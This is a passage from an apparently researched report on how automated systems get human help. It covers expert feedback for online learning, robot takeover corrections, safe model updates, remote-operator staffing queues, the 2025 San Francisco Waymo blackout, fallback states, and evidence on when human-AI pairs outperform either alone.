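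No expert could supply 29,800 labels during a dive. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PB-OEL*, therefore tested a cheaper kind of feedback, in which the expert only says whether the predicted level is right or wrong. Their system combines ten models and gives more weight to those that have recently been right. After a "wrong", it lowers its score for the rejected level and keeps the scores for the other two. The table compares it with Streaming Random Patches, the most accurate of the established methods on average, for different shares of readings with full labels:

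| Readings with a full label | PB-OEL | Streaming Random Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.7% | 73.3% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 92.6% |
| 4% | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| 100% | 99.2% | 98.8% |

PB-OEL has a large advantage when full labels are very scarce, but almost none once 4% or more of the readings have them. The 0% row still requires a lot of human work, because somebody has to judge every prediction as right or wrong. Marking a prediction as right also confirms the correct level, so a system with 95.7% accuracy learns the true label of almost 96% of readings. The result shows that simpler answers can be enough, but it doesn't show that the system could learn from only a few of them.

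In both studies by Hu and colleagues, stored labels stood in for an expert. These labels arrived immediately, never contradicted the scoring and took no effort to produce. A live expert would be slower and would sometimes be wrong. The recording also contained far more danger than most plants produce, since 35% of the readings were labelled "unsafe". Overall accuracy does not distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, and this distinction matters more when danger is rare.

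With right-or-wrong feedback, PB-OEL learns only about the level it outputs, so it sometimes picks a less likely level at random to test it. This is also harmless on a recording but could be dangerous during a dive, because the crew could see "safe" when the system had rated "unsafe" as more likely. A live version could show the crew its best estimate and send the test question to an expert separately.

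*Safety assessment for dynamic systems* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes research on this kind of data-driven monitoring as still in its early stages. The journal accepted the survey in July 2023 but did not publish it until April 2026, so it predates the studies of Lite-RVFL and PB-OEL.

### Learning from takeovers

A robot needs more detailed teaching than a monitoring model, because it has to learn a whole sequence of movements. Its policy, the model that turns camera images and other inputs into movements, often starts by imitating human demonstrations. But skilled demonstrators make few mistakes, so if the robot drifts a centimetre off course, it may reach a position that none of them was in, make a larger error there and drift further.

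Earlier research addressed this by collecting human actions in the situations the robot itself gets into. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the idea to DAgger, a method that asks an expert what to do in those situations. In human-gated DAgger, the expert watches and decides when to take over and give control back. *Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Industries* describes a test with an automated car, in simulation and on a real vehicle. The policy trained with human-gated DAgger learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger, and had better results on collisions and road departures. The researchers also used the policy's average uncertainty at takeover to estimate when leaving it in control was unsafe.

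*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) shows how a correction becomes training data:

1. The robot works while a short-term memory continuously stores its latest camera images and positions.
2. The operator sees it heading for trouble and presses a trigger on a virtual-reality controller.
3. The operator's movements immediately replace the robot's.
4. The software saves the correction together with the stored moments before it, so the policy can learn to recognise the situation.
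5. Engineers add these short recordings to the training data and retrain the policy.

Corrections usually make up a small part of the data, so some methods give them more weight. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 steps a robot records come from takeovers. If training draws steps at random, about 5% are corrections. If engineers raise this share to half, training uses each takeover step 19 times as often as each ordinary one. According to *UniIntervene++*, a method called Sirius also treats takeovers as evidence of how much the operator trusts the robot. If the operator lets the robot continue, its actions were probably acceptable, while the actions just before a takeover probably were not.

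Engineers can update the policy by retraining it on all the data, fine-tuning it on the corrections alone, or training a small additional model, called a residual, that adjusts the policy's output. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) compares these methods. The residual gave the best results on both of the study's tasks when it also received force measurements and learned from small corrections. The original policy stays unchanged, so engineers can remove the residual if it causes problems. Most such methods update the residual in batches, but *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) updates it after each episode in which the operator takes over, while the operator continues to correct the robot.

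### What 96 robots learned

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides the largest test. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used up to 96 two-armed robots on five tasks, including folding a T-shirt, assembling a stool and packing a phone into its box. The researchers tested every policy 120 times per task on two robots that had not supplied training data. Average success rose in two stages:

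| Source of learning | Average success |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers | 81.0% |
| The same, then the robots' own attempts | 97.3% |

In the last stage, operators only marked each attempt as a success or failure and reset the equipment, and nobody demonstrated or corrected a movement. After a failure, the software took up to three seconds of recording from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trained more often on what the successful robots had done in those moments.

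In phone packing with 16 robots, training with this selection raised the policy's success rate from 79.2% to 86.7%. When the software trained equally on all the policy's successful attempts, the rate fell below its starting point, to 64.2%.

Six people also controlled the robots remotely and succeeded about 80.6% of the time on average, almost the same as the 81.0% that the policies reached after takeovers. This suggests that policies may struggle to get much better than the people they copy. The similar averages could be a coincidence, though, because the results differed more on individual tasks. On phone charging, for example, people succeeded in about 72% of attempts and the policy in 60%.

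More takeovers also brought diminishing returns. Adding robots to the takeover stage no longer improved phone charging or phone packing, and it reduced success on stool assembly. This may be because the operators could not watch and correct so many robots.

The last stage reduced the need for skilled work but still required many people. During phone packing, each robot finished an attempt about every four minutes. If an operator needs 30 seconds to judge an attempt and reset the table, one person can serve at most eight robots, and the fleet of 96 needs at least 12 people. Operators also monitored safety throughout. The success rates count only completed tasks, not how often a robot came close to hurting someone or damaging something.

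### How updates go wrong

Forgetting old readings faster helps a model recover from drift, but it also makes the model more sensitive to a wrong label, such as one from a tired expert. In Lite-RVFL, the newest reading has about 0.6% of the total weight. A model that weights all readings equally would give it 0.007% after 15,000 readings, about 90 times less.

Experts may also disagree. If the day shift calls a reading "generally safe" and the night shift calls it "unsafe", the contradiction looks like real drift, and a detector might discard a good model at every change of shift. Liu and colleagues suggest that software should flag doubtful labels for experts to judge again. A second opinion is most useful for labels that would change many predictions.

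How a system collects feedback can also affect the answers. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment in which people evaluated how a robot moved around them. Feedback that people volunteered reflected their sense of safety better than feedback the system requested. A query rule that picks the most informative moment for the model may therefore interrupt people when they answer less well.

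Corrections can teach a robot a bad habit even if each one prevents an immediate problem. An operator who always steers widely around a harmless cable teaches the robot to do the same. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, takeover training on a single robot sometimes reduced success below the starting level, perhaps because the policy had adapted to one operator and one workstation. The takeover itself can also cause problems. *ROVE* (2026) cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robotic hand jump and perform worse afterwards. A policy trained to copy the whole recording may also learn the jump.

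Some corrections contain earlier people's habits. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) considers users who only nudge the robot, so that the recorded action is a mixture:

recorded action = (1 − α) × robot's action + α × user's preferred action

If α is 0.3, the recording is 70% the robot's own choice, which reflects what previous users taught it. If the first user teaches the robot to grip too hard and the second nudges it towards a better position, the second user's data will still contain much of the hard grip, even if engineers later delete everything the first user recorded.

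A system that requests labels only when its confidence is low misses the mistakes it makes with high confidence, as with the weld station. After the change of raw material, the pump model might assign a 99% probability to a blockage when the reading is 46 amps. *Active Incremental Learning for Health State Assessment of Dynamic Systems* (2022) adds a detector that requests labels for unfamiliar data, including unfamiliar forms of a known condition. This helps with new kinds of readings, but not with the 46-amp reading, which is familiar and has changed only in meaning.

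Random checks can find errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the model is confidently wrong about 2% of readings, labelling 150 readings at random has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the share is 0.1%, the chance is only 14%. Random selection is also useful at the start, when few labels exist. *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022) reports that it then outperforms most active-learning rules for deep neural networks, presumably because a model trained on so few labels is poor at selecting which examples to label next.

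An update can also erase something the model used to do well. If the plant uses thick material for three months and then returns to the old one, a model that forgets quickly will have to relearn the old meaning of 46 amps. This is a nuisance for a common reading, but for a rare danger, the model may have no new example to learn from until the danger occurs. Engineers can prevent the model from forgetting rare dangers by permanently keeping examples of them in the training data.

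### A safe way to release an update

These failures are easier to catch if the system does not act on new learning immediately. For the pump model, a safe procedure could have five steps:

1. **Hold the change.** The working model stays as it is, and a copy learns from the new labels. A second engineer checks any labels that contradict earlier ones.
2. **Test the copy on fixed cases.** These include ordinary readings, rare dangers and every past failure, and the copy never trains on them. Engineers compare results for each type of case, because a gain on common readings can hide a loss on dangerous ones.
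3. **Run both models in parallel.** The copy receives live readings, but only the old model can raise alarms. If they disagree on 0.5% of 10,000 daily readings, engineers have 50 cases to examine.
4. **Release the copy gradually.** It first controls the alarms for one pump, then for several, while engineers watch for an increase in false alarms or missed blockages.
5. **Keep a way back.** The old model remains available, and engineers decide in advance which results will make them restore it.

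The fixed tests must include enough dangerous cases. If the copy detects all 30 recorded blockages, its true miss rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 blockages without a miss. Few plants have recorded that many, so engineers may have to create some in simulation or on a test rig, and these may differ from real ones.

A parallel run is less informative for a robot because the old policy controls the arm, so the new one is tested only in situations that the old one gets into. The new policy may propose a good movement at each moment but fail once its own movements determine what happens next. Engineers therefore also need supervised trials in which the new policy controls a robot. Small trials can miss a decline, because a drop in the success rate from 98.3% to 97.5% over 120 attempts is only one more failure.

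Holding an update for testing also keeps the old model in use during drift. The submersible's criteria changed within a single dive, so a week of testing would make online learning useless there. One compromise is to run both models and use the more cautious result. The updated model can then add warnings immediately, but it cannot cancel any until it has passed the tests. This increases false alarms for a while, and it works only if one option is clearly safer. That may not be true for a robot holding a heavy part, since stopping and continuing can both be dangerous.

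To undo an update, engineers need a record of what changed. In *Who Taught the Robot That?*, the log for each session stores the corrections, who made them and when, the robot's own action at each correction, and a copy of the policy before the update. It also stores the random seed and number of training steps, so replaying the updates in order reproduces the current policy exactly. If one operator's corrections turn out to be harmful, engineers can restore the copy from before that person's first session and replay only the later sessions by other people. But if those people only nudged the robot, their recordings still contain part of the harmful behaviour, and someone may have to record the corrections again.

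## Staffing the help and keeping the system safe while it waits

Learning can make help requests rarer, but people still have to answer the rest. How long a machine waits depends on how many people are on duty and how many other machines need help at once. Operators of these systems therefore have to plan the staffing and what each machine does while it waits.

### How many machines one person can serve

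Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can serve. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from the neglect time, which is how long a robot can run unattended before its performance drops below an acceptable level:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a robot runs alone for 19 minutes and then needs one minute of help, one person can serve 19/1 + 1 = 20 robots. The added 1 is the robot receiving help.

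The rule works only if the robots take turns perfectly. With 20 robots the operator has no free minute, so each robot must need help exactly when the previous one no longer does. The rule also leaves out the time an operator takes to notice a problem. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add both kinds of delay:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

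If each robot in the example waits one minute before help begins, the estimate falls from 20 to 10.5. Cummings and Mitchell tested their version in a simulation where one person supervised four military drones. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by up to 67%, mostly because operators did not notice that a drone needed them. The estimate still fell by 36% when the drones were automated enough to need people only in exceptional cases. Cummings and Mitchell also cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time.

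Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, because the operator has to remember what every robot is doing. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in a search task Olsen and Wood studied, adding robots brought diminishing returns after about eight. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested one person guiding four robots at once. The arrangement cut the maximum operator time for 20 scenes from 100 minutes to 25, but the robots planned slightly more slowly and succeeded less often.

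Researchers still use the rule for rough planning. *FleetScape* (2026) used a version without the "+ 1" to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for an experiment. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) used trials with a single robot to estimate that an operator shared by ten robots would be busy between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages do not set a maximum for how many alerts arrive at once or how long a robot waits.

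### A queue with four or five operators

Call centres plan their staffing with the Erlang C formula, which gives the probability that a caller has to wait. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. If λ is the number of requests per minute, μ the number that one operator can answer per minute, *N* the number of operators and *A* = λ/μ, then:

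*B* = (*A*ᴺ / *N*!) × *N* / (*N* − *A*)

P(wait) = *B* / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᴺ⁻¹/(*N* − 1)! + *B*)

mean wait = P(wait) / (*N*μ − λ)

Suppose 60 robots each ask for help once every 20 minutes, and each answer takes one minute on average. Then λ = 3, μ = 1 and *A* = 3. With four operators, *B* = 3.375 × 4 = 13.5 and the other terms add up to 13, so the probability of waiting is 13.5/26.5, or 51%. The mean wait is 0.51 minutes, or about 31 seconds.

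| Operators | Time busy | Requests that wait | Mean wait | Requests that wait over a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | Nearly all | Keeps growing | Nearly all |
| 4 | 75% | 51% | 31 s | 19% |
| 5 | 60% | 24% | 7 s | 3% |
| 6 | 50% | 10% | 2 s | 0.5% |

At 20 robots per person, the fan-out rule gives three operators, who could not keep up. Four operators keep the average wait tolerable but are busy more than 70% of the time. Adding a fifth cuts the average wait by more than three quarters.

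If requests double to six per minute, five operators can answer only five of them each minute, so the backlog grows by about 60 requests per hour.

The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, at a constant average rate, and that most answers are short but a few are long. It also assumes that the operators are interchangeable, answer requests in order of arrival and take no breaks. Finally, it assumes that new requests keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are waiting. In reality, a waiting robot sends no new requests, so the formula overstates waits in a small fleet, and a backlog eventually stops growing. After the doubling, the queue would level off with an average of about 12 of the 60 robots standing still, and the operators would keep up only because that share of the fleet was idle.

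Some requests cannot wait. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) models people who remotely supervise cars as they merge onto freeways. If every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised, so the model uses a related formula that counts such requests as missed. With the figures above, five operators would miss 11% of requests.

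Hickert and colleagues simulated a day of traffic at 1,097 merge points in three Californian counties. Remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in every car, and sharing supervisors between counties reduced the number further. Sharing helps because one site is often quiet when another is busy. In the robot example, if two sites with 60 robots and four operators each combine their queues, the mean wait falls from 31 seconds to 11 with the same eight operators.

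### Why requests arrive together

Sharing operators helps much less when one cause affects every machine at once. A power cut can put out all the traffic lights in a district, a new product in shiny packaging can cause problems for every picking robot in a warehouse on the same morning, and a software fault can reach a whole fleet within minutes. If all 60 robots request help at the same moment, five operators need 12 minutes to handle the requests, and the average wait rises from seven seconds to five and a half minutes.

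In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) study requests for help that arrive in batches. In their model, software simulates several possible futures for a car and sends each one to a different person, so a single car creates many tasks at once. They find that batches strongly affect performance, and they calculate staffing from the probability that a batch exceeds the available capacity.

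In an extreme example from Goodall, every vehicle in the United States drives itself and needs five minutes of help every 397 hours. Working in shifts, 19,072 remote operators could support them all. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston alone at any moment. If all of those needed a remote driver at once, all 19,072 operators could serve at most 13% of them.

At least 100 robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in a fleet-wide failure in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reports that a suspected system failure triggered safety stops, which stranded some passengers on an expressway and led to minor collisions. Police reported no injuries. City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a man who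 spent nearly two hours in a car on a ring road while trucks passed on both sides. When he used the car's screen to call for help, the system repeatedly disconnected the call.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that they can go, then wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

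Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began returning some cars to its depots because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual level and the agents' answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park or recall the cars.

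At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to be the number of stops, since it is almost twice the number of cars in the area.

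People had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In January, Waymo had told the regulator that its cars obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

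City dispatchers called Waymo's telephone line for emergency services 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally called Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the streets. The city's emergency director complained that first responders had become "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

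In the days after the blackout, several experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo says the cause was the backlog of requests. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Waymo has not published the number of requests or the waiting times, so outsiders cannot tell how much each problem contributed.

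The safety engineer Phil Koopman told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads. In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, Missy Cummings, co-author of the drone study above, disputed that the event was rare, saying that California "loses power all the time".

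Waymo has since added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. This replaces hundreds of similar answers with one, but cars then cross more dark intersections without a person checking. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company described a new system for prioritising problems and more training for the people who answer the emergency line. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

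Power cuts also create situations that confirmations do not solve. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its cars in November 2026 partly because of how they handled such intersections.

### What 70 agents for 3,000 cars does not show

At the hearing, Waymo also declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although it had published worldwide figures two weeks earlier. About 70 agents, including the team that handles emergencies, were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The figures date from February 2026, so they may not describe the staffing during the blackout.

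The same ratio could hold whether the cars need a lot of help or very little. Hickert and colleagues mention that Cruise, a former robotaxi company, averaged one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At that rate, the four million miles that Waymo's cars drive each week would produce about 80 to 160 requests per minute. If each request took 20 seconds to handle, an average of 27 to 53 of the 70 agents would be busy at any time. If requests were a hundred times less frequent, the average would be less than one.

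It also does not show what happens in a surge. Suppose 400 cars in a blacked-out district each ask for confirmation every two minutes, and each answer takes 20 seconds. Answering them would occupy 67 agents, almost the entire worldwide team, though these cars make up only 13% of the fleet. To judge whether staffing is sufficient, a regulator would need the peak request rate, the slowest response times, the number of agents qualified for each task and the number of people on call.

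### Fallback states and time limits

No company can staff for every surge in requests for help, so each machine needs a fallback state that is safe even if no one answers. Stopping is enough for a picking robot above a bin, because nothing else depends on its movement. A car that stops at a dark intersection avoids a collision for the moment but may block an ambulance, and one that stops on an expressway may cause a crash.

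In a chemical plant, stopping everything can be the most dangerous response. If a half-finished batch gives off heat, switching off the stirrer and the cooling lets the temperature rise. A better fallback may be to stop adding ingredients but continue to stir and cool. Even this may be safe for only a few hours if the mixture thickens or decomposes. It also requires electricity, and a power failure may have caused the help request.

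A system that waits for help can also use up the energy it needs to reach a safer state. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in San Francisco's holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. A car in a jam therefore needs to leave while it still has enough charge to reach a parking space.

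The standard that defines levels of driving automation calls a vehicle's fallback state a "minimal risk condition". Smith wants the standard to set minimum requirements for this condition. He argues that a car that simply pauses in an active traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong in a lower category of automation.

Engineers can calculate the longest acceptable wait by working backwards from the danger:

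time limit = time until waiting becomes dangerous − time needed to reach the fallback state − safety margin

If a batch will overheat in 15 minutes, cooling it takes six minutes, and engineers want a three-minute margin, the system must start cooling it if no answer has come within six minutes. A car that will reach a closed lane in 12 seconds, needs five seconds to pull over and keeps a two-second margin can wait five seconds for an answer. An agent who takes "a matter of seconds" may answer too late, so the car should ask earlier or slow down while it waits.

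The limit also determines how many operators the system needs. If the 60 robots wait at most one minute for an operator, about a fifth of requests would exceed the limit with four operators, 3% with five and 0.5% with six. The actual shares would be slightly lower, because robots that give up shorten the queue for the others. Frequent fallbacks may be acceptable in a warehouse, but on a public road they could require more staff, fewer requests or a better place to stop.

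A fixed limit wastes time when the backlog is already known. If 40 requests are ahead of a car and five operators each answer one per minute, the car will wait about eight minutes. Software that receives the queue length can send the car into a side street before it reaches the intersection. The car still needs the fixed limit for when this information is unavailable, because a power cut may also disable the mobile network.

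### Triage, extra staff and load tests

When requests exceed capacity, answering them in order of arrival can leave a car in front of a fire station waiting behind one in a car park. Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011), in *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation*, warn that failing to focus on high-priority tasks in time can be catastrophic. Suppose five of the 60 simultaneous requests in the earlier example are urgent. If operators answer in random order, the urgent requests wait five and a half minutes on average. If operators answer the urgent requests first, those requests do not wait at all, and the average wait for the others rises only to six minutes.

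Answering vehicles' requests by urgency alone may put them in the wrong order. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering the car at the back achieves nothing until the one in front has moved, so the software has to treat the jam as one problem. It should also remove requests that a machine has resolved on its own, as Waymo's cars usually do before the answer arrives.

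Extra staff are most useful if they start soon after a backlog begins to form. Suppose six requests arrive each minute and five operators handle one each. After an hour, the backlog is 60 requests. Five more operators would double the capacity to ten per minute and clear the backlog in 15 minutes. If they had started after ten minutes, clearing it would have taken two and a half. The extra staff need to be on call and have the same training as the regular operators. A simulation by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo suggests that operators may be more effective when they work below their maximum, so some spare capacity is also worth having on ordinary days.

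A company can also reduce demand by refusing new trips, keeping cars out of the affected area and parking those already there. In San Francisco, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of service. If the company agreed on a threshold in advance, such as a certain number of cars waiting for more than two minutes, the manager on duty could act without a long discussion.

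Load tests show, before an emergency, whether these plans work. Koopman suggested that Waymo hold mock disaster drills and invite city officials. In a basic test, engineers send simulated requests to real operators at twice the normal rate, then at five times, and finally from every machine at once. They record the average and slowest response times and check where each machine would stop. The test should also cover the emergency telephone line and the crews who collect stranded vehicles, since both can become backlogged.

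Each test should use a different shared cause, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that floodwater up to three feet deep in places stalled several Waymo cars in November 2026. Marking a blackout region reduces questions about dark traffic signals, but it would not have helped in that flood.

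## How good people's answers are, and when the pair beats either alone

Even a timely answer helps only if it is better than the machine's own best guess. *DVQI* (2023), which describes an inspection system for circuit boards, cites a study by Sandia National Laboratories in which inspectors missed 20% to 30% of defects across several kinds of inspection. With the illustrative costs used earlier for the weld station, asking an inspector who misses 25% of defects is worthwhile only when the probability of a defect is between about 2.7% and 10%. With a perfect inspector, the range was 2% to 60%.

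### Two tests for a pair

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) distinguishes "human augmentation", in which a person does better with AI than alone, from "human-AI synergy", in which the two together do better than either alone. When an AI system is already more accurate than the person helping it, getting help is worthwhile only if it produces synergy, because otherwise the system would do at least as well alone.

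A person helped by an AI can easily do better than they would alone but no better than the AI alone. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), every worker became more accurate after seeing an AI's recommendations, but only 24.7% beat the AI's own accuracy of 85%. That share fell to 18.5% when a human-resources specialist could see how much the workers relied on the AI.

A person who is less accurate than the machine can still improve the result if their mistakes fall on different cases. Suppose a model judges 900 of 1,000 seams correctly and an inspector judges 850 correctly. These totals fit very different patterns of error:

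| | Mistakes mostly on different seams | Mistakes on the same seams |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 770 | 850 |
| Only the model right | 130 | 50 |
| Only the inspector right | 80 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 100 |
| Best possible result for the pair | 980 | 900 |

If the station and the inspector make mistakes on the same seams, the inspector cannot add anything. If their mistakes mostly fall on different seams, the pair could get 980 right, but only if the station hands over the 80 seams that it gets wrong and the inspector gets right, and keeps the 130 for which the reverse is true. Handing over every seam would gain the 80 and lose the 130. If the station hands over 200 seams that include 60 of the 80 and 20 of the 130, the pair gets 940 right.

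### What the meta-analyses found

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions, which gave 370 results in total. The review measures effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

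| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Pair against people alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| – when choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| – when creating content | +0.19 |
| – when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| – when people were better alone | +0.46 |

The gain from pairing people with AI to create content could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the loss when the pair makes choices. Most help requests in industry involve a choice, such as deciding whether a seam is sound or which lane is closed.

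Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how much people's ability relative to the AI's affects the pair's accuracy. It used the same design, the same kind of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

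Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, express this as a condition, which they prove in an online appendix. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the person's accuracy without advice. The AI alone does better than a person it advises when:

[*a* / (1 − *a*)] / [*h* / (1 − *h*)] > (share of wrong advice ignored) / (share of correct advice ignored)

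The right side counts only advice that could change the result: wrong advice when the person would have been right, and correct advice when the person would have been wrong.

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time and the person 80%, and their errors are independent. The left side is 19/4 = 4.75. If the person ignores 60% of the wrong advice and 20% of the correct advice, the right side is 3, and the assisted person is right 93.6% of the time, less often than the AI alone. If the person ignores only 10% of the correct advice, the right side rises to 6, and the assisted person is right 95.5% of the time.

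The experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis mostly involved older kinds of AI, but generative AI has produced a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a pipeline of AI agents that finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the averages. By 26 October 2026 it covered 420 papers. On average, pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers didn't test the AI alone. Without eight outliers, it shrinks to −0.20 but remains statistically significant.

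Pairs in the 2026 analysis did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The result is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work this way may also differ in other ways, and the researchers' manual checks of the pipeline were small.

Neither meta-analysis provides much evidence about machines that ask for help. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. During deployment, the person often gives the help and the AI acts on it. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (*g* = 0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

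### When the machine delegates

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared both directions in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*. They had 449 people classify 100 photographs of animals and everyday objects, choosing from ten labels for each. The AI was the image classifier GoogLeNet Inception v3.

| Who classified the images | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
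| AI alone | 77.0% |
| People, who could pass images to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI, which could pass images to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect division of the images | 89.9% |

The AI passed an image to a person when its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. This rule raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, compared with the 12.9 points that a perfect division of the images would have added. Almost all of the 146 people in that group improved on the result the AI achieved alone, and only three made it worse.

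People who could delegate images to the AI did not do significantly better than people who could not. They often failed to recognise which images they would get wrong. Among the harder images, they delegated the very difficult ones no more often than the moderately difficult ones. In a second experiment, with 453 people, the software sent the AI every image a person was less than fully certain about. Accuracy was still not significantly different from the AI's alone, partly because people were wrong on about 13% of the images for which they reported the highest certainty.

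The 87% is probably too high for a real help desk. Fügener and colleagues calculated it by pairing the AI with answers from people who had already classified all 100 images. These people did not know an AI was involved, and they saw easy images among the difficult ones. A helper who receives only difficult cases all day may become tired or discouraged, or start to assume that every case contains a problem.

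The AI also had unusually reliable confidence scores. It predicted that it would be right on 76.9% of the images and was right on 77%. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave difficult questions on specialist knowledge, long documents and deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025. The model answered 68.9% correctly, and the people's majority answer was correct on 49.9%. Confidence was less informative here, so dividing the questions between the people and the model by confidence raised accuracy to only 69.3%.

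People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect division of questions between them would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The software achieved less than a twentieth of that gain because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The participants were not specialists, whereas a factory would normally send a difficult case to someone who knows the product.

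### Factory inspection

The best factory evidence comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw the AI's quality score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap highlighting the suspicious area of the board.

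| | Balanced accuracy | Defects found |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95.6% | 92.9% |
| Workers with the score | 88.6% | 82.0% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 96.3% | 93.0% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good boards approved and the share of defective boards rejected. With only a score, the workers did clearly worse than the AI, mostly because they overruled it when it was right. With a heatmap, 73.1% of them did better than the AI.

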